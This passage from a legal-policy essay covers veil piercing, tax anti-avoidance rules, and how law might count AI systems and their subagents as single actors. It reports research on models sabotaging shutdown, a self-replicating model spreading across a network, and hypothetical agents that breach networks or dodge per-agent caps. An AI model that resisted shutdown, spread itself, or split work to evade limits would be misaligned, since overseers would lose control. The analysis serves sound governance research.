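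To test this theory, Macey and Mitts gathered 9,380 opinions and sorted a random sample of 1,000 by hand, according to whether the court had pierced the veil, refused to, or merely mentioned the doctrine. They used this sample to train a computer program, which sorted the rest with about 77 percent accuracy. They then measured how strongly each two-word phrase was associated with the outcome. The ten strongest phrases linked to each purpose had an average score between 1.1 and 1.6, compared with 0.4 for ten phrases about too little capital. A second program grouped phrases that tended to occur together into three topics, which roughly matched the three purposes.

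The method covers far more opinions than anyone could code by hand, and researchers do not have to guess which of a judge's stated reasons was the real one. But it is better at detecting what a case is about than why the judge decided it that way. An opinion about a bankrupt company will contain the word "bankruptcy" whatever the judge's motive. Macey and Mitts also ignored whether a phrase pointed towards piercing or against it. Their strongest phrase for the statutory purpose was "workmen's compensation", yet Thompson found that courts pierced the veil in only 5 of 39 such cases. They can answer that a statute's purpose sometimes requires a court to respect the company. This is reasonable but makes the theory hard to disprove and less useful to a lawyer predicting a result.

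Macey and Mitts argue that courts never pierce the veil for lack of capital alone and always have a better reason. This finding is also hard to reconcile with the docket data, in which alleging a lack of capital improved a creditor's chances. In one Californian case, someone drowned in a swimming pool run by a company with almost no assets. The court stressed the company's "trifling" capital, but Macey and Mitts think the real justification for liability was that the company had ignored the legal requirement for a board of three directors, who might have insisted on a lifeguard. That is possible, but it replaces the reason the court emphasized with a guess about what a board would have done.

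Gevurtz (2025), in *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil*, applied a simpler test to more than 300 decisions in favor of creditors, spanning almost four years. He asked whether each court could rationally have found that the owner had deceived creditors or siphoned off the company's assets, two grounds for piercing that most scholars accept. In about three quarters of the cases, it could have. Some of the remaining decisions may have had other good grounds, such as the purpose of a statute, so courts could have clearly overreached in well under a quarter of the cases.

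This is the best available answer to the charge that courts pierce the veil without good reason, because it is based on the facts of the cases rather than the labels courts gave them. But the test is lenient, since it depends only on what a court could have found. The sample also contains only successful claims, so it cannot reveal cases where a court protected an owner who did the same things as the owners who lost. Suppose 600 owners had all drained their companies, and judges tossed a coin in each case and pierced the veil in 300. All 300 decisions would pass Gevurtz's test, though nobody could have predicted which owners would lose. To measure predictability, a researcher would have to compare those decisions with the 300 refusals, or give the same file to many judges and see how often they agreed.

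## General anti-avoidance rules in tax law

American legislatures have mostly left veil piercing to judges, but in tax law many legislatures have told courts to look past the form of a transaction. A general anti-avoidance rule, or GAAR, lets the authorities deny a tax benefit that someone obtained by following the wording of the law while defeating its purpose. It can cover schemes that nobody had invented when the legislature passed it, whereas a specific rule, such as a list of relatives whose shares count as the taxpayer's own, covers only the schemes its drafters described.

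Canada adopted its general rule in 1988. For years before that, whenever Parliament closed a loophole, tax advisers had looked for another in the new wording. The Supreme Court of Canada recounted in *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023) that corporate tax revenue in 1985–86 fell $1.2 billion short of forecasts, which officials blamed largely on companies' unexpected use of old losses. With the general rule in place, Parliament could repeal some of the specific ones.

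In 1936, the House of Lords held in a case about the Duke of Westminster that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax. Under Canada's general anti-avoidance rule, Canadians may still do so unless they abuse the law's provisions.

### Canada's three steps

A Canadian court asks three questions:

1. Did a transaction, or a series of them, produce a tax benefit? The government assumes that it did, and the taxpayer has to refute this.
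2. Was any transaction in the series an avoidance transaction? Until 2024 this meant one that the taxpayer did not carry out primarily for a genuine purpose other than tax. The taxpayer has to prove such a purpose.
3. Did the avoidance transaction abuse the provisions that the taxpayer relied on? The government has to prove that it did.

Most disputes concern abuse. The court first works out why Parliament enacted the provision, using its wording, its place in the Act and its history. It then compares that reason with what the transactions achieved.

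### A company worth more for its losses

In 2007, Forbes Medi-Tech, a Canadian company that researched drugs and food additives, had about $90 million of unused losses, research expenses and tax credits. Canadian companies can set old losses against profits for up to 20 years, but Forbes had six months of cash left and no prospect of profits. Its finance chief thought the company could raise about 4 cents for each dollar of these tax deductions by letting another business use them.

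Section 111(5) of Canada's Income Tax Act stops a company from using its old losses after someone acquires control of it, unless it carries on the same or a similar business. Courts read "control" as de jure control, which generally means enough votes to elect most of the board. Matco, a venture capital company, therefore arranged to get what it needed from Forbes without a majority of the votes.

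In 2008 Forbes moved its assets and debts to a new parent company, Newco, and became a shell with little left but its tax deductions. Matco paid about $3 million for a debenture that it could convert into 79 percent of the shell's equity but only 35 percent of its votes. Matco also guaranteed Newco at least $800,000 more for the remaining shares, even if Newco had no opportunity to sell them. In return, Newco promised to do its best to install a board of three that included Matco's nominee. Without Matco's consent, the shell could not issue shares, pay dividends, sign contracts or do anything else except consider the business that Matco would propose. If Newco rejected that business, it would lose the guarantee.

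The parties also took care not to meet the test for control. An agreement among all of a company's shareholders counts towards de jure control in Canada, so Matco's managing director bought 100 shares through a company that did not sign the parties' agreement. If anyone acquired control, Newco would have to buy back the debenture and pay Matco another $1 million.

Matco then found Deans Knight Capital Management, a fund manager that wanted to buy corporate debt cheaply during the financial crisis. The shell took the name Deans Knight, raised over $100 million from the public in March 2009 and deducted nearly $65 million of the old losses and expenses from its profits. A new company could have run the same business but would have had no losses to deduct.

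Under section 111(5), only votes counted, and by the final appeal everyone accepted that Matco had not acquired control within the section's wording. A test of votes or value would probably have caught Matco's 79 percent equity stake. Congress adopted such a test for foreign subsidiaries after companies gave half the votes to friendly shareholders.

### "Actual control" and its functional equivalent

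The Tax Court held that section 111(5) was meant to stop newcomers from exploiting a company's losses through "effective control". It decided that Matco had no such control because Deans Knight had taken part freely and Newco could have sold its shares to someone else or kept them.

The Federal Court of Appeal largely agreed about the purpose but preferred the term "actual control", whether obtained through votes or otherwise. It applied almost the same test to the same contract but reached the opposite result. It found that Matco's vetoes gave Matco control in general, and that Newco could not realistically refuse Matco's proposal because refusing would have meant giving up the guaranteed money.

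The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the appeal court's result by seven votes to one but criticized its reasoning. Justice Rowe wrote that both lower courts had turned the provision's purpose into another legal test. Parliament had chosen control as the means of achieving that purpose. Parliament's reason for the provision was that a company with new owners and a new business is in effect a new taxpayer, and one taxpayer generally cannot deduct another's losses.

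On that view the case was fairly simple, because Deans Knight had new assets, new shareholders and a new business, and only the tax deductions connected it to Forbes. Rowe also found that the contract had given Matco the "functional equivalent" of an acquisition of control. The contract determined who sat on the board and left the directors almost powerless. Newco had most of the votes at the time, but it needed Matco's consent to change the by-laws, receive a dividend or dissolve the company. Deans Knight Income Corporation (2023) announced that it would forfeit about $21.6 million in prepaid tax.

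Rowe added that a deal without de jure control will not always be abusive, which leaves companies to guess which deals are. A bank may also restrict a borrower's mergers, dividends and new debts. Matco's contract went further because the company had no other business to run and could not look for one.

If the 30 percent cap came with a similar general rule, a regulator could use it against an investor whose friend had signed a contract like Newco's, even if the friend was not on any list of relatives or affiliates. But the rule would do little to help the regulator prove that the friend had made an unwritten promise to vote as the investor asked. The judges could compare Matco's rights with a controlling shareholder's because the parties had written them down.

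### Justice Côté's dissent

Justice Côté would have allowed the deductions because she thought Parliament had deliberately chosen de jure control. Since 1988 the Act has used a separate phrase where Parliament wants courts to consider control in practice, and section 111(5) does not contain it. She argued that if Parliament leaves an obvious gap, it probably means to. In 2021 the court had refused to apply the GAAR to investors who used a treaty exemption through Luxembourg, even if they had little connection with that country. Rowe replied that Canada had accepted this use of the treaty to attract investment, whereas Parliament had tried for decades to stop people from trading in losses.

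Côté also denied that a contract can be equivalent to voting power. A court can order a company to comply with its own constitution, but a shareholder who has signed an outside agreement still has the legal power to vote in breach of that agreement. The trial judge had heard the witnesses and found that Newco had a real choice about selling its shares, and Côté thought the majority should have respected that finding.

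She made another good point about Rowe's statement that the purpose was to prevent unrelated parties from "acquiring" companies for their losses. To acquire a company is to gain control of it, so Rowe had not managed to leave control out. His result is easier to defend than his method, because although Newco was free to sell to others, few buyers would want shares in an empty company that could do nothing without Matco's consent.

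Tax lawyers disagreed about what the case had decided. Ding (2023), in *Blurred Lines*, saw it as a step towards a "results-driven" rule. Suarez, Goldbach and Egberts, who had represented the Canadian Chamber of Commerce in the case, emphasized in their note *Deans Knight* that the court had kept de jure control as the standard and rejected the lower threshold of actual control. A lawyer advising a company on a transaction would give quite different advice depending on which reading they accepted.

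### The British test and its panel

The United Kingdom's General Anti-Abuse Rule has applied since July 2013. As ICAS's *Dirty dozen* explains, it covers arrangements that have a tax advantage as a main purpose. These arrangements are abusive if nobody could reasonably regard using them as "a reasonable course of action". A judge who thinks a scheme unreasonable must therefore ask whether someone else could reasonably disagree. This "double reasonableness" test protects taxpayers in doubtful cases.

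Courts consider whether the result fits the principles behind the law, whether the taxpayer is exploiting a flaw in it, and whether the arrangement includes contrived steps. In the Canadian case, the purchase of 100 shares by a company that would not sign the agreement would be a good example of a contrived step.

HMRC, the British tax authority, must generally ask an advisory panel for an opinion before it can use the rule. Three panel members consider each case. According to Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022), courts must take the opinion into account but need not follow it, and HMRC has to prove that an arrangement is abusive.

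When HMRC set up the panel, Tax Research UK's *The new General Anti-Abuse Rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) warned that the panel's members would have a very narrow view of what is reasonable. It predicted that each member would almost have a veto, because HMRC would hardly ever proceed if even one of them defended a scheme.

A minister told Parliament in April 2019 that every opinion had favoured HMRC, and Tax Adviser reports that every panel had been unanimous as of June 2022. One exception to this pattern of favouring HMRC came in April 2022, when the GAAR Advisory Panel (2022) found it reasonable for a company's owner to repay a loan through transactions between group companies. In a more typical opinion from July 2026, the GAAR Advisory Panel (2026) found a scheme for disguising pay unreasonable.

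But HMRC chooses the cases and may refer mostly blatant ones. Tax Adviser counted 19 published opinions by June 2022, at least 80 percent of them about contrived employment schemes. The count excludes unpublished opinions, and HMRC publishes an opinion only if it can make it anonymous, according to its *Tax avoidance* (2017). By then HMRC had applied the panel's opinions through more than 3,700 notices, because many people buy the same marketed scheme. The panel has helped HMRC deal with many similar schemes, but its published opinions give little guidance to a company with an unusual one.

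### When does economic substance matter?

The court in Garlock's case did not need the economic substance doctrine, a judge-made rule that Congress wrote into section 7701(o) of the tax code in 2010. A transaction passes only if, apart from federal income tax effects, it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for entering into it. The test applies only where the doctrine is "relevant", a term the statute does not define. Under the statute, courts must decide relevance as if Congress had never passed the section.

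In *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), the U.S. Tax Court considered a businessman who had set up two insurance companies to insure his other businesses. RSM explains that his businesses wanted to deduct the premiums while the insurers paid no tax on them. The court found that the arrangements lacked economic substance. It also held unanimously that a judge must decide whether the economic substance doctrine is relevant before applying its two-part test. Miller & Chevalier's *Tax Court Decision in Patel Clarifies Scope of the Economic Substance Doctrine* concludes that this requirement makes the doctrine much less of a threat to routine transactions.

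The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a broader approach in April 2026. Liberty Global, a telecommunications group, had used a plan called Project Soy to move a foreign subsidiary out from under its American parent without paying US tax. Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court* explains that the plan exploited a gap between the effective dates of two parts of the 2017 tax law, a deduction for dividends from foreign subsidiaries and a new tax on some of those subsidiaries' income. Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026) reports that the plan generated $2.4 billion of foreign earnings, for which the company claimed the deduction.

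The judges denied it by two votes to one. Proskauer's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion* reports the majority's view that the doctrine is relevant at least when a taxpayer mechanically uses the tax code "to obtain a benefit not intended by Congress". This is close to Canada's question about abuse, although the rest of section 7701(o) is about the taxpayer's economic position and motives.

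Which steps the judges examined also affected the result. Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine* notes that the judges assessed the plan as a whole, even though some steps might have been basic business transactions that the doctrine would not ordinarily reach. A company that defends each step separately may therefore lose. The Canadian rule works similarly, since one avoidance transaction is enough for the rule to cover the whole series.

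Federal Tax Procedure's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026) calls the steps farcical and the ruling correct. Davis Polk says the ruling offers little guidance and is in tension with *Patel*. Bloomberg Law's *Liberty Global Wants Redo of Its $110 Million Tax Refund Appeal* (2026) reports that the company asked the full court in June to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would confuse taxpayers. In August, the dissenting judge objected in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026) that the majority left too much for courts and the government to clarify.

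### What a failed scheme costs

If the authorities only take back the benefit, a taxpayer who loses is not much worse off than one who never tried. Suppose a scheme costs $1 million in fees and would save $10 million in tax. Let p be the chance that it fails and f the penalty as a fraction of the tax. The scheme is worth trying if

(1 − p) × 10 − p × f × 10 > 1, that is, if p < 0.9 / (1 + f).

| Rule | Penalty | Scheme is worth trying if the chance of failure is below |
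|---|---|---|
| Canada before 2024 | None under the general rule | 90 percent |
| Canada since 2024 | 25 percent | 72 percent |
| United States | 40 percent | 64 percent |
| United Kingdom | 60 percent | 56 percent |

The chance of failure depends partly on whether the authorities notice the scheme, so even the British penalty would not deter a taxpayer who expected to go unnoticed. The American penalty is halved for taxpayers who properly disclose the transaction. National Law Review's *Tax Court Confirms Codified Economic Substance Doctrine Requires Threshold Relevancy Determination* (2025) reports that, under *Patel*, they must disclose it when they file the return, not later.

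Canada added its penalty in June 2024 as part of a broader reform. Taxpayers can avoid it by disclosing the transaction in time, and the authorities now have three more years to reassess undisclosed transactions. The second step now covers a transaction if a tax benefit was one of its main purposes, even if not the primary one. Parliament also made a significant lack of economic substance an important sign of abuse, though not proof of it.

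Suarez and colleagues had argued that *Deans Knight* weakened the case for the reform, since the government had won under the old rule. That case shows why Canada might not want to rely on economic substance alone. The company raised over $100 million from outside investors and used it to buy risky debt, so its business was real and only its right to the losses was doubtful.

### Do vague rules deter planning cheaply?

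The American legal scholar David Weisbach made an influential case for vague anti-avoidance rules in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). Kaplow's reasoning about rules and standards implies that lawmakers should write detailed rules for common transactions and leave rare ones to a standard. Weisbach observed that this advice is harder to follow in tax law, because a rare transaction becomes common once advisers discover that a rule taxes it too lightly. Drafters who rely on rules alone must therefore cover endless strange transactions that nobody would carry out except to save tax. If a general standard deals with those, the ordinary rules can stay short. The standard can also save money without being applied in court, by deterring schemes that would take up lawyers' and officials' time.

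Critics reply that a vague rule also imposes a cost on honest planning. Suppose a company reorganizes for sound business reasons and is entitled to save $10 million in tax, but sees a 20 percent chance that a court will wrongly call the deal abusive. With a 25 percent penalty, an adverse ruling would cost it $12.5 million, so the expected cost of that risk is $2.5 million. The company might abandon the deal or pay for a more complicated one. Côté worried that uncertainty about control would discourage people from investing in struggling companies, which often have old losses.

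Côté was also concerned that judges and officials would start from the result they wanted. This concern is hard to dismiss, because two courts reached opposite conclusions about whether Matco had control. Rowe replied that the rule affects few transactions, mostly by well-advised companies that can judge the risk. He noted that Deans Knight had warned investors in its own prospectus that the authorities might successfully challenge the deductions. Côté answered that such warnings are common and do not show that a deal is abusive.

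Weisbach's argument is convincing for transactions that make sense only as a way to save tax, such as moving a business into a shell with unrelated losses. If a vague rule discourages these, the public loses little. The argument is weaker for deals with mixed purposes, and Canada's 2024 amendments bring more of those deals within its rule. The British test gives such deals some protection by requiring HMRC to show that nobody could reasonably defend them.

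### Does avoidance fall?

Few researchers have tested whether general anti-avoidance rules (GAARs) reduce avoidance. In a preliminary draft, *The general anti-avoidance rule*, Cowx and Kerr (2020) studied companies from 1998 to 2017 in countries that introduced or strengthened a GAAR during that period. They measured each company's reported tax as a share of its pre-tax profit, adjusting for changes in the official tax rate and differences between companies, such as size and debt. With a GAAR in place, this share was at least two percentage points higher, so a company with a pre-tax profit of $100 million would report at least $2 million more tax. Almost all of the effect came from companies that had previously avoided more tax than was typical for their country.

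The draft also compared whole countries and found that a GAAR was associated with an increase in corporate tax revenue of 0.6 to 0.7 percent of GDP. This seems too large to be the effect of one rule. Rich countries typically collect around 3 percent of GDP in corporate tax, so revenue would have grown by about a fifth. By comparison, if a company's tax share rises from 25 to 27 percent, its tax grows by less than a tenth. Governments often pass a GAAR together with other reforms, which may explain part of the difference.

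The published version, *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule* (Cowx and Kerr 2024), used a stronger design, stacked difference-in-differences, which lines up the reforms by date and compares the change among affected companies with the change among others over the same years. Avoidance again fell significantly, both under conventional GAARs and under rules based on economic substance. The effect was strongest among heavy avoiders and where the taxpayer bears the burden of proof.

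Leung, Richardson and Taylor (2019), in *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance*, found that avoidance also fell among 517 Chinese companies after China introduced a GAAR in January 2008. But a new corporate tax law took effect the same day and cut the main rate from 33 to 25 percent, which reduced the gain from avoidance. A before-and-after comparison cannot easily separate the effect of the GAAR from that of the rate cut.

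One result from a 2017 study by Johansson and colleagues, which Cowx and Kerr discuss, points weakly the other way. The study linked several kinds of anti-avoidance rules to less profit shifting by multinationals, but the link was weaker when the measure also included GAARs and rules on controlled foreign companies. The researchers did not test whether the difference could be due to chance, and a combined measure cannot isolate the effect of a GAAR.

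The studies provide much less evidence about the burden on honest planners. In their draft, Cowx and Kerr found that companies' reported tax rates became less volatile after a GAAR, which is some evidence against the fear that such rules make taxes unpredictable. But this result did not hold when they added American companies, and steadier tax rates could also mean that companies had given up legitimate deals. Judging by their finding about the burden of proof, a government can probably deter more avoidance by making taxpayers prove that their transactions are not abusive, but honest taxpayers would then have to prove it too.

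## Identifying which AI systems count as one actor

Every test so far starts with units that the law can already count, such as people, who have bodies and names, and companies, which are entered in a register. The dispute is about which of them belong together. AI systems have no such agreed unit. Suppose a stock exchange lets each AI agent trade at most $10,000 a day. One user runs 50 instances of a model, and a million other people use the same model. If the exchange counts each instance as an agent, the user can trade $500,000 a day. If it counts the whole model as one agent, a million and one people have to share $10,000 a day. The limit is too loose in the first case and too strict in the second, and either mistake occurs before anyone has asked who controls what.

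### Candidate units

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and all copies of the model share them. Philosophers have discussed whether the right unit is the weights, a running copy or something else, mostly because they want to know where an AI system's mind would be if it had one. The table combines candidates from *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) with two larger units. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes the difficulties with those larger units.

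| Candidate | Reason to count it as one | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model, defined by its weights | Retraining it affects every copy | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
| The hardware that runs it | It has a location and an owner | One conversation may move between data centres, and one chip may serve many conversations |
| An instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation | Information passes from each step to the next | Some services switch models in mid-conversation |
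| A thread, meaning a whole conversation whichever models take part | It lasts as long as the conversation | It combines different models |
| A deployment with its memory | It keeps instructions and records between conversations | Its model and memory can change bit by bit until nothing original remains |
| An orchestrating agent with its subagents | They work on the same task | Subagents may come from several companies and exist only briefly |

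*This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports a similar list of six ways to define an AI "self", which also includes a lineage and a character.

Beckmann and Butlin think the instance is a stronger candidate than the model, the hardware or the thread. To predict the next token (a word or part of one), a model uses stored information about every earlier position in the conversation. In Llama 3 70B, 64,000 links, each carrying 128 numbers, connect position 101 to the 100 positions before it. Beckmann and Butlin cite these links in reply to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who had objected that little besides the transcript connects one step with the next. But they also take seriously the idea that many instances could share one persona. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, even though the instances exchange no information.

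These arguments concern minds, and a lawmaker may have other reasons for choosing what to count as one actor. A regulator that recalls a model for giving dangerous advice would choose the weights, because every copy has the fault. The exchange would probably choose everything that one user runs. Beckmann and Butlin accept that there may be no single correct answer.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues imagine a user in 2030 who lets an AI agent fix a slow internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service based on another company's model, and sends small open-source agents to examine nearby routers. The FBI arrives three months later because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the agent that approved the change. The original agent and its copies could count as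 one actor or as 18, and the other companies' agents could be separate actors or parts of the same one.

Thin identity ties each act of an AI system to a human principal, much as banks have to identify who is behind an account. A victim then knows whom to sue. Users have a reason to make this tracing difficult because they risk liability, and they can start another instance far more easily than they could set up a shell company.

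Thick identity sorts AI systems into units with stable, coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law will also need it because people delegate tasks to AI agents to avoid watching every step. They compare a harmful AI agent to a shop employee who turns violent. The law may hold the shop liable for poor supervision, but it also punishes the employee, who could have prevented the violence most easily. An AI agent may likewise avoid causing harm if that would mean losing resources it needs for its goal, whether or not it feels anything.

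A penalty works only if it falls on the right unit. In another of their examples, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. If each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, the law has to punish both. The right unit to punish therefore depends on whether the twins have the same goals, whereas most tests for companies are based on shareholdings, votes or instructions.

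Shutdown experiments provide some evidence on whether AI systems treat their copies as part of themselves. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when the instructions warned that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend concern to their copies. The evidence is weak because the warning also drew attention to survival, which might increase resistance even in a system that ignored its copies. A better test would keep the shutdown warning and vary only the number of copies.

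### A company run by AI systems

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", instead of asking officials to work out which AI systems share goals. Identified people would own the A-corp, and AI systems would run it. It could own property, make contracts and be sued, and a public registry would record its owners.

An AI manager would hold the A-corp's master key, a secret code that authorizes acts on its behalf. The manager could give other agents tokens with narrower powers, for instance to inspect a network's settings or to spend up to $100. Each act would carry a digital signature, so a bank could immediately check an agent's authority, and investigators could later trace the act through the tokens to the master key and the owners. The A-corp would have to answer for every act its keys authorized and could not shift the blame to a subagent.

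This solves the problem of thin identity for any agent that uses an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues would eventually make A-corps compulsory for AI agents that deal with the public, since a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to insist on a registered one. They argue that A-corps would also produce thick identity, without anyone designing it:

1. AI agents need resources for almost any goal, above all computing power, without which they cannot run.
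2. The A-corp owns these resources, and a court can take them if it causes harm.
3. Any agent with the master key can spend them, and the manager has no legal remedy if it shares the key with the wrong one.
4. The manager therefore gives broad powers only to agents that share its goals, and narrow powers to the rest.
5. The A-corp as a whole then behaves like one actor with one set of goals.

Managers will make mistakes, and selection among A-corps is supposed to correct them. If two agents with different goals both hold an A-corp's key, each has a reason to spend the A-corp's money before the other does. The A-corp then runs out of assets and stops operating, while better-organized ones continue.

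### Do scarce resources produce coherent goals?

The first steps are plausible. Arbel and colleagues built a simulation to show that language models change their choices when the legal payoffs change. But the fourth step requires judging another agent's goals and guarding a key for months, which is harder than responding to a payoff.

Selection helps only if divided control ruins the A-corps that have it. Suppose two groups of A-corps start with equal assets. Those with coherent goals grow by 10 percent a year, and those with divided control grow by 5 percent. After 15 years, the divided group has about half the assets of the coherent group, but about twice what it started with. Ordinary companies also survive internal conflict. Enron, for example, operated for years while members of its finance staff managed entities on the other side of its deals.

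An A-corp's owners can also take money out as dividends. Arbel and colleagues concede that owners might empty an A-corp whose AI managers spent its assets on their own goals, which would leave few assets for a court to seize or for the managers to protect.

The largest gap concerns relations between A-corps. Suppose two copies of a model manage one A-corp each, and either copy's goal is met if the other succeeds. Taking one A-corp's assets may then deter neither copy. Scarcity can make each A-corp coherent without making it independent of the others. The investor who faces a 30 percent cap could also get around it by owning three A-corps that hold 15 percent each. Arbel and colleagues expect registration costs to stop people from creating an A-corp for every instance, but the investor needs only three. A regulator would still need a test for when to treat several A-corps as one actor.

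Arbel and colleagues also consider whether A-corps would be dangerous. One worry is that an AI system might behave well only until its A-corp was rich enough to defy people. They reply that courts could see and seize the money, that a lawful way to gain resources makes breaking the law less attractive, and that other A-corps would have reasons to resist. These replies are reassuring only while the courts are stronger than the A-corp. Another worry is that AI systems would come to control much of the economy. They answer that the profits of automation have to go somewhere and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. They also respond to the objection that they credit software with human desires, saying that their argument depends only on how AI agents behave.

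### Identifiers, registries and tracing

Other proposals avoid the question of goals. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving each instance of a system an ID. It defines an instance by its user and its context window, which is the text the model can take into account. Even asking a chatbot to regenerate an answer creates a new instance. The ID could include safety test results, past incidents and links to any instances it started or that started it. If an agent launched many others to run an influence campaign, an investigator could follow the links back to it.

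Giving each instance its own ID works better for investigations than for enforcing limits, because a user who reaches a limit can open a new chat. Attackers could also forge an ID or attach a genuine one to their own instance. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs and would still let instances without them use online services.

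*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering larger units. In its system, AULA, each agent has a register entry tied to a responsible person or company. Any copy or subagent that the agent creates must be registered under that entry before it first acts, and can never have more authority than its creator. The agent and everything it has created form a "collection", and withdrawing the agent's authority disables them all. Because the unit is defined by delegated authority, officials can identify it from the records without knowing anything about the agents' goals.

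The effect of each proposal on the trading limit depends on how the user starts the 50 instances.

| Proposal | One agent starts the other 49 | The user starts all 50 separately |
|---|---|---|
| IDs for instances | 50 IDs with links between them | 50 IDs, which only information about the user would connect |
| AULA | One collection | 50 entries with the same responsible person |
| A-corps | One A-corp, if all of them use its key | One A-corp, or as many as the user registers |

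A user can get around a limit on each unit by creating more units, unless the exchange also asks who is behind the agents. AULA's public registry would not help the exchange much to find this out, because it leaves out names. The exchange would have to get the names from the agents or the registrar.

AULA also depends on registered businesses refusing to deal with unregistered agents. Their refusal would not stop someone from running a copy of an openly available model on their own hardware. Blycha and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which such a model spread to all eight machines in a network in four of five trials, although the researchers had made the machines trivial to break into. Blycha and colleagues are inviting governments and companies to discuss using AULA, but have not yet published results from a simulation that will measure how much harm it prevents.

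*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a way to identify the people responsible after harm has occurred. In its example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system launches several subagents that copy protected material on a large scale. Nobody can sue the AI systems, and the user gave only a general, lawful instruction. A court would examine how the system pursued its goal, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, as substitutes for intent, foresight and care. It would then draw a causal graph connecting the AI systems to the developers, deployers and users, and divide the blame among these people. This could work without settling which AI systems count as one actor, but only once there is harm to investigate, so it would not help the exchange apply a limit in advance.

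Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, also traces responsibility to a human. According to Blycha and colleagues, the legal scholar Noam Kolt sees a perverse incentive in it. A principal's liability depends on how much control it has over the agent, so a company might escape liability by failing to control its AI. Kolt would instead divide liability among those who design, deploy and use the system, based on their ability to prevent the harm and pay for it. The presumption from the Akzo case avoids a similar incentive for parent companies. Kolt also asks when an AI agent should be allowed to create subagents. A human agent generally needs the principal's consent to delegate, but an AI agent can create subagents faster than anyone could review them.

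### What current law counts

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, places extra duties on "large" developers of advanced models, meaning those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller. A developer with revenue of $300 million therefore cannot avoid these duties by keeping another $250 million in a sister company.

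SB 53 has no rule for deciding which AI systems count as one actor. One of the risks it covers is that a model evades the control of its developer or user. Arbel and colleagues object that the Act does not specify how to attribute the evasion when a system consists of millions of instances and starts subagents. This omission has little effect on the Act's present duties, which fall on the developer whichever instance misbehaves. But a law that capped what one AI system could own or do would need a way to decide which instances and subagents belong to the same system.

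Blycha and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk systems to register them in a database before putting them on the market. The database lists products and does not constrain what a system does once it is running. They think it probably leaves out most AI agents.

Some American states have considered whether software can run a legal entity. Arbel and colleagues point to Wyoming and Tennessee, which recognize organizations that make decisions through an algorithm. Mukherjee and Chang note that Idaho and Utah have barred AI from legal personhood. An A-corp might be compatible with such a ban, because the legal person would be the company, not the AI systems that run it. But Delaware requires corporate directors to be human, so AI systems could not form the board of an ordinary corporation there.

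## Applying legal control criteria to an AI system's copies, subagents and intermediaries

A limit on an AI system's power has to specify which entities' power counts toward it. A cap on the money an AI agent can control achieves little if its copies and subagents can each control the same amount. Engineers who write limits into an AI system's goals face much the same problem as lawmakers who cap what one person can own.

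### A penalty on changes in power

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a limit of this kind, which they call attainable utility preservation. It discourages an agent from greatly changing what it is able to achieve. The designer gives the agent a main task and a set of other goals, which can be random. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could pursue each of those goals afterwards, and how well it could pursue them if it did nothing. The penalty is the sum of the differences:

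penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ is the best score the agent could expect on goal i. The agent then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s),

where R is the reward for the main task, λ is the weight of the penalty, and the scale is usually the sum of the scores after doing nothing.

Suppose there are two such goals, and doing nothing would leave the agent able to score 10 on each. Buying a warehouse would raise the first score to 16 and lower the second to 8. The penalty is 6 + 2 = 8 and the scale is 20, so with λ at 0.5 the purchase reduces the agent's reward by 0.5 × 8/20 = 0.2 points. The penalty counts gains as well as losses because an agent that escaped being switched off would gain abilities compared with doing nothing.

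In small simulated worlds, as few as five random goals could be enough to keep an agent from causing damage that nobody had told it to avoid. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) builds on the same penalty but notes that the original version offers no principled way to choose λ.

Each score in the formula describes what one agent could do. Later research found that measuring only the agent's own abilities can miss power that a subagent holds. The penalty's designer therefore needs a rule for whose abilities to include, and the law's attribution tests are one possible source.

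### Twenty-one agents under one cap

Suppose a payment service lets each AI agent spend at most $1,000 a day. A company asks an AI agent to equip a new office, and this orchestrator divides the work among 20 subagents:

- Twelve run the same model as the orchestrator, which started them.
- Five run another developer's model, but the orchestrator started them too, and they pay from the company's account.
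- Three belong to an outside purchasing service, which pays with its own money and charges the company a fixed price.

The orchestrator and the subagents each spend $900, for a total of $18,900. Every agent is within the limit, like the investor's three helpers with 15 percent each.

Lawmakers wrote the legal tests for people and companies. Applying them to these 21 agents is an analogy, not current law or a published proposal.

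| Test | Subagents that count with the orchestrator | Combined spending |
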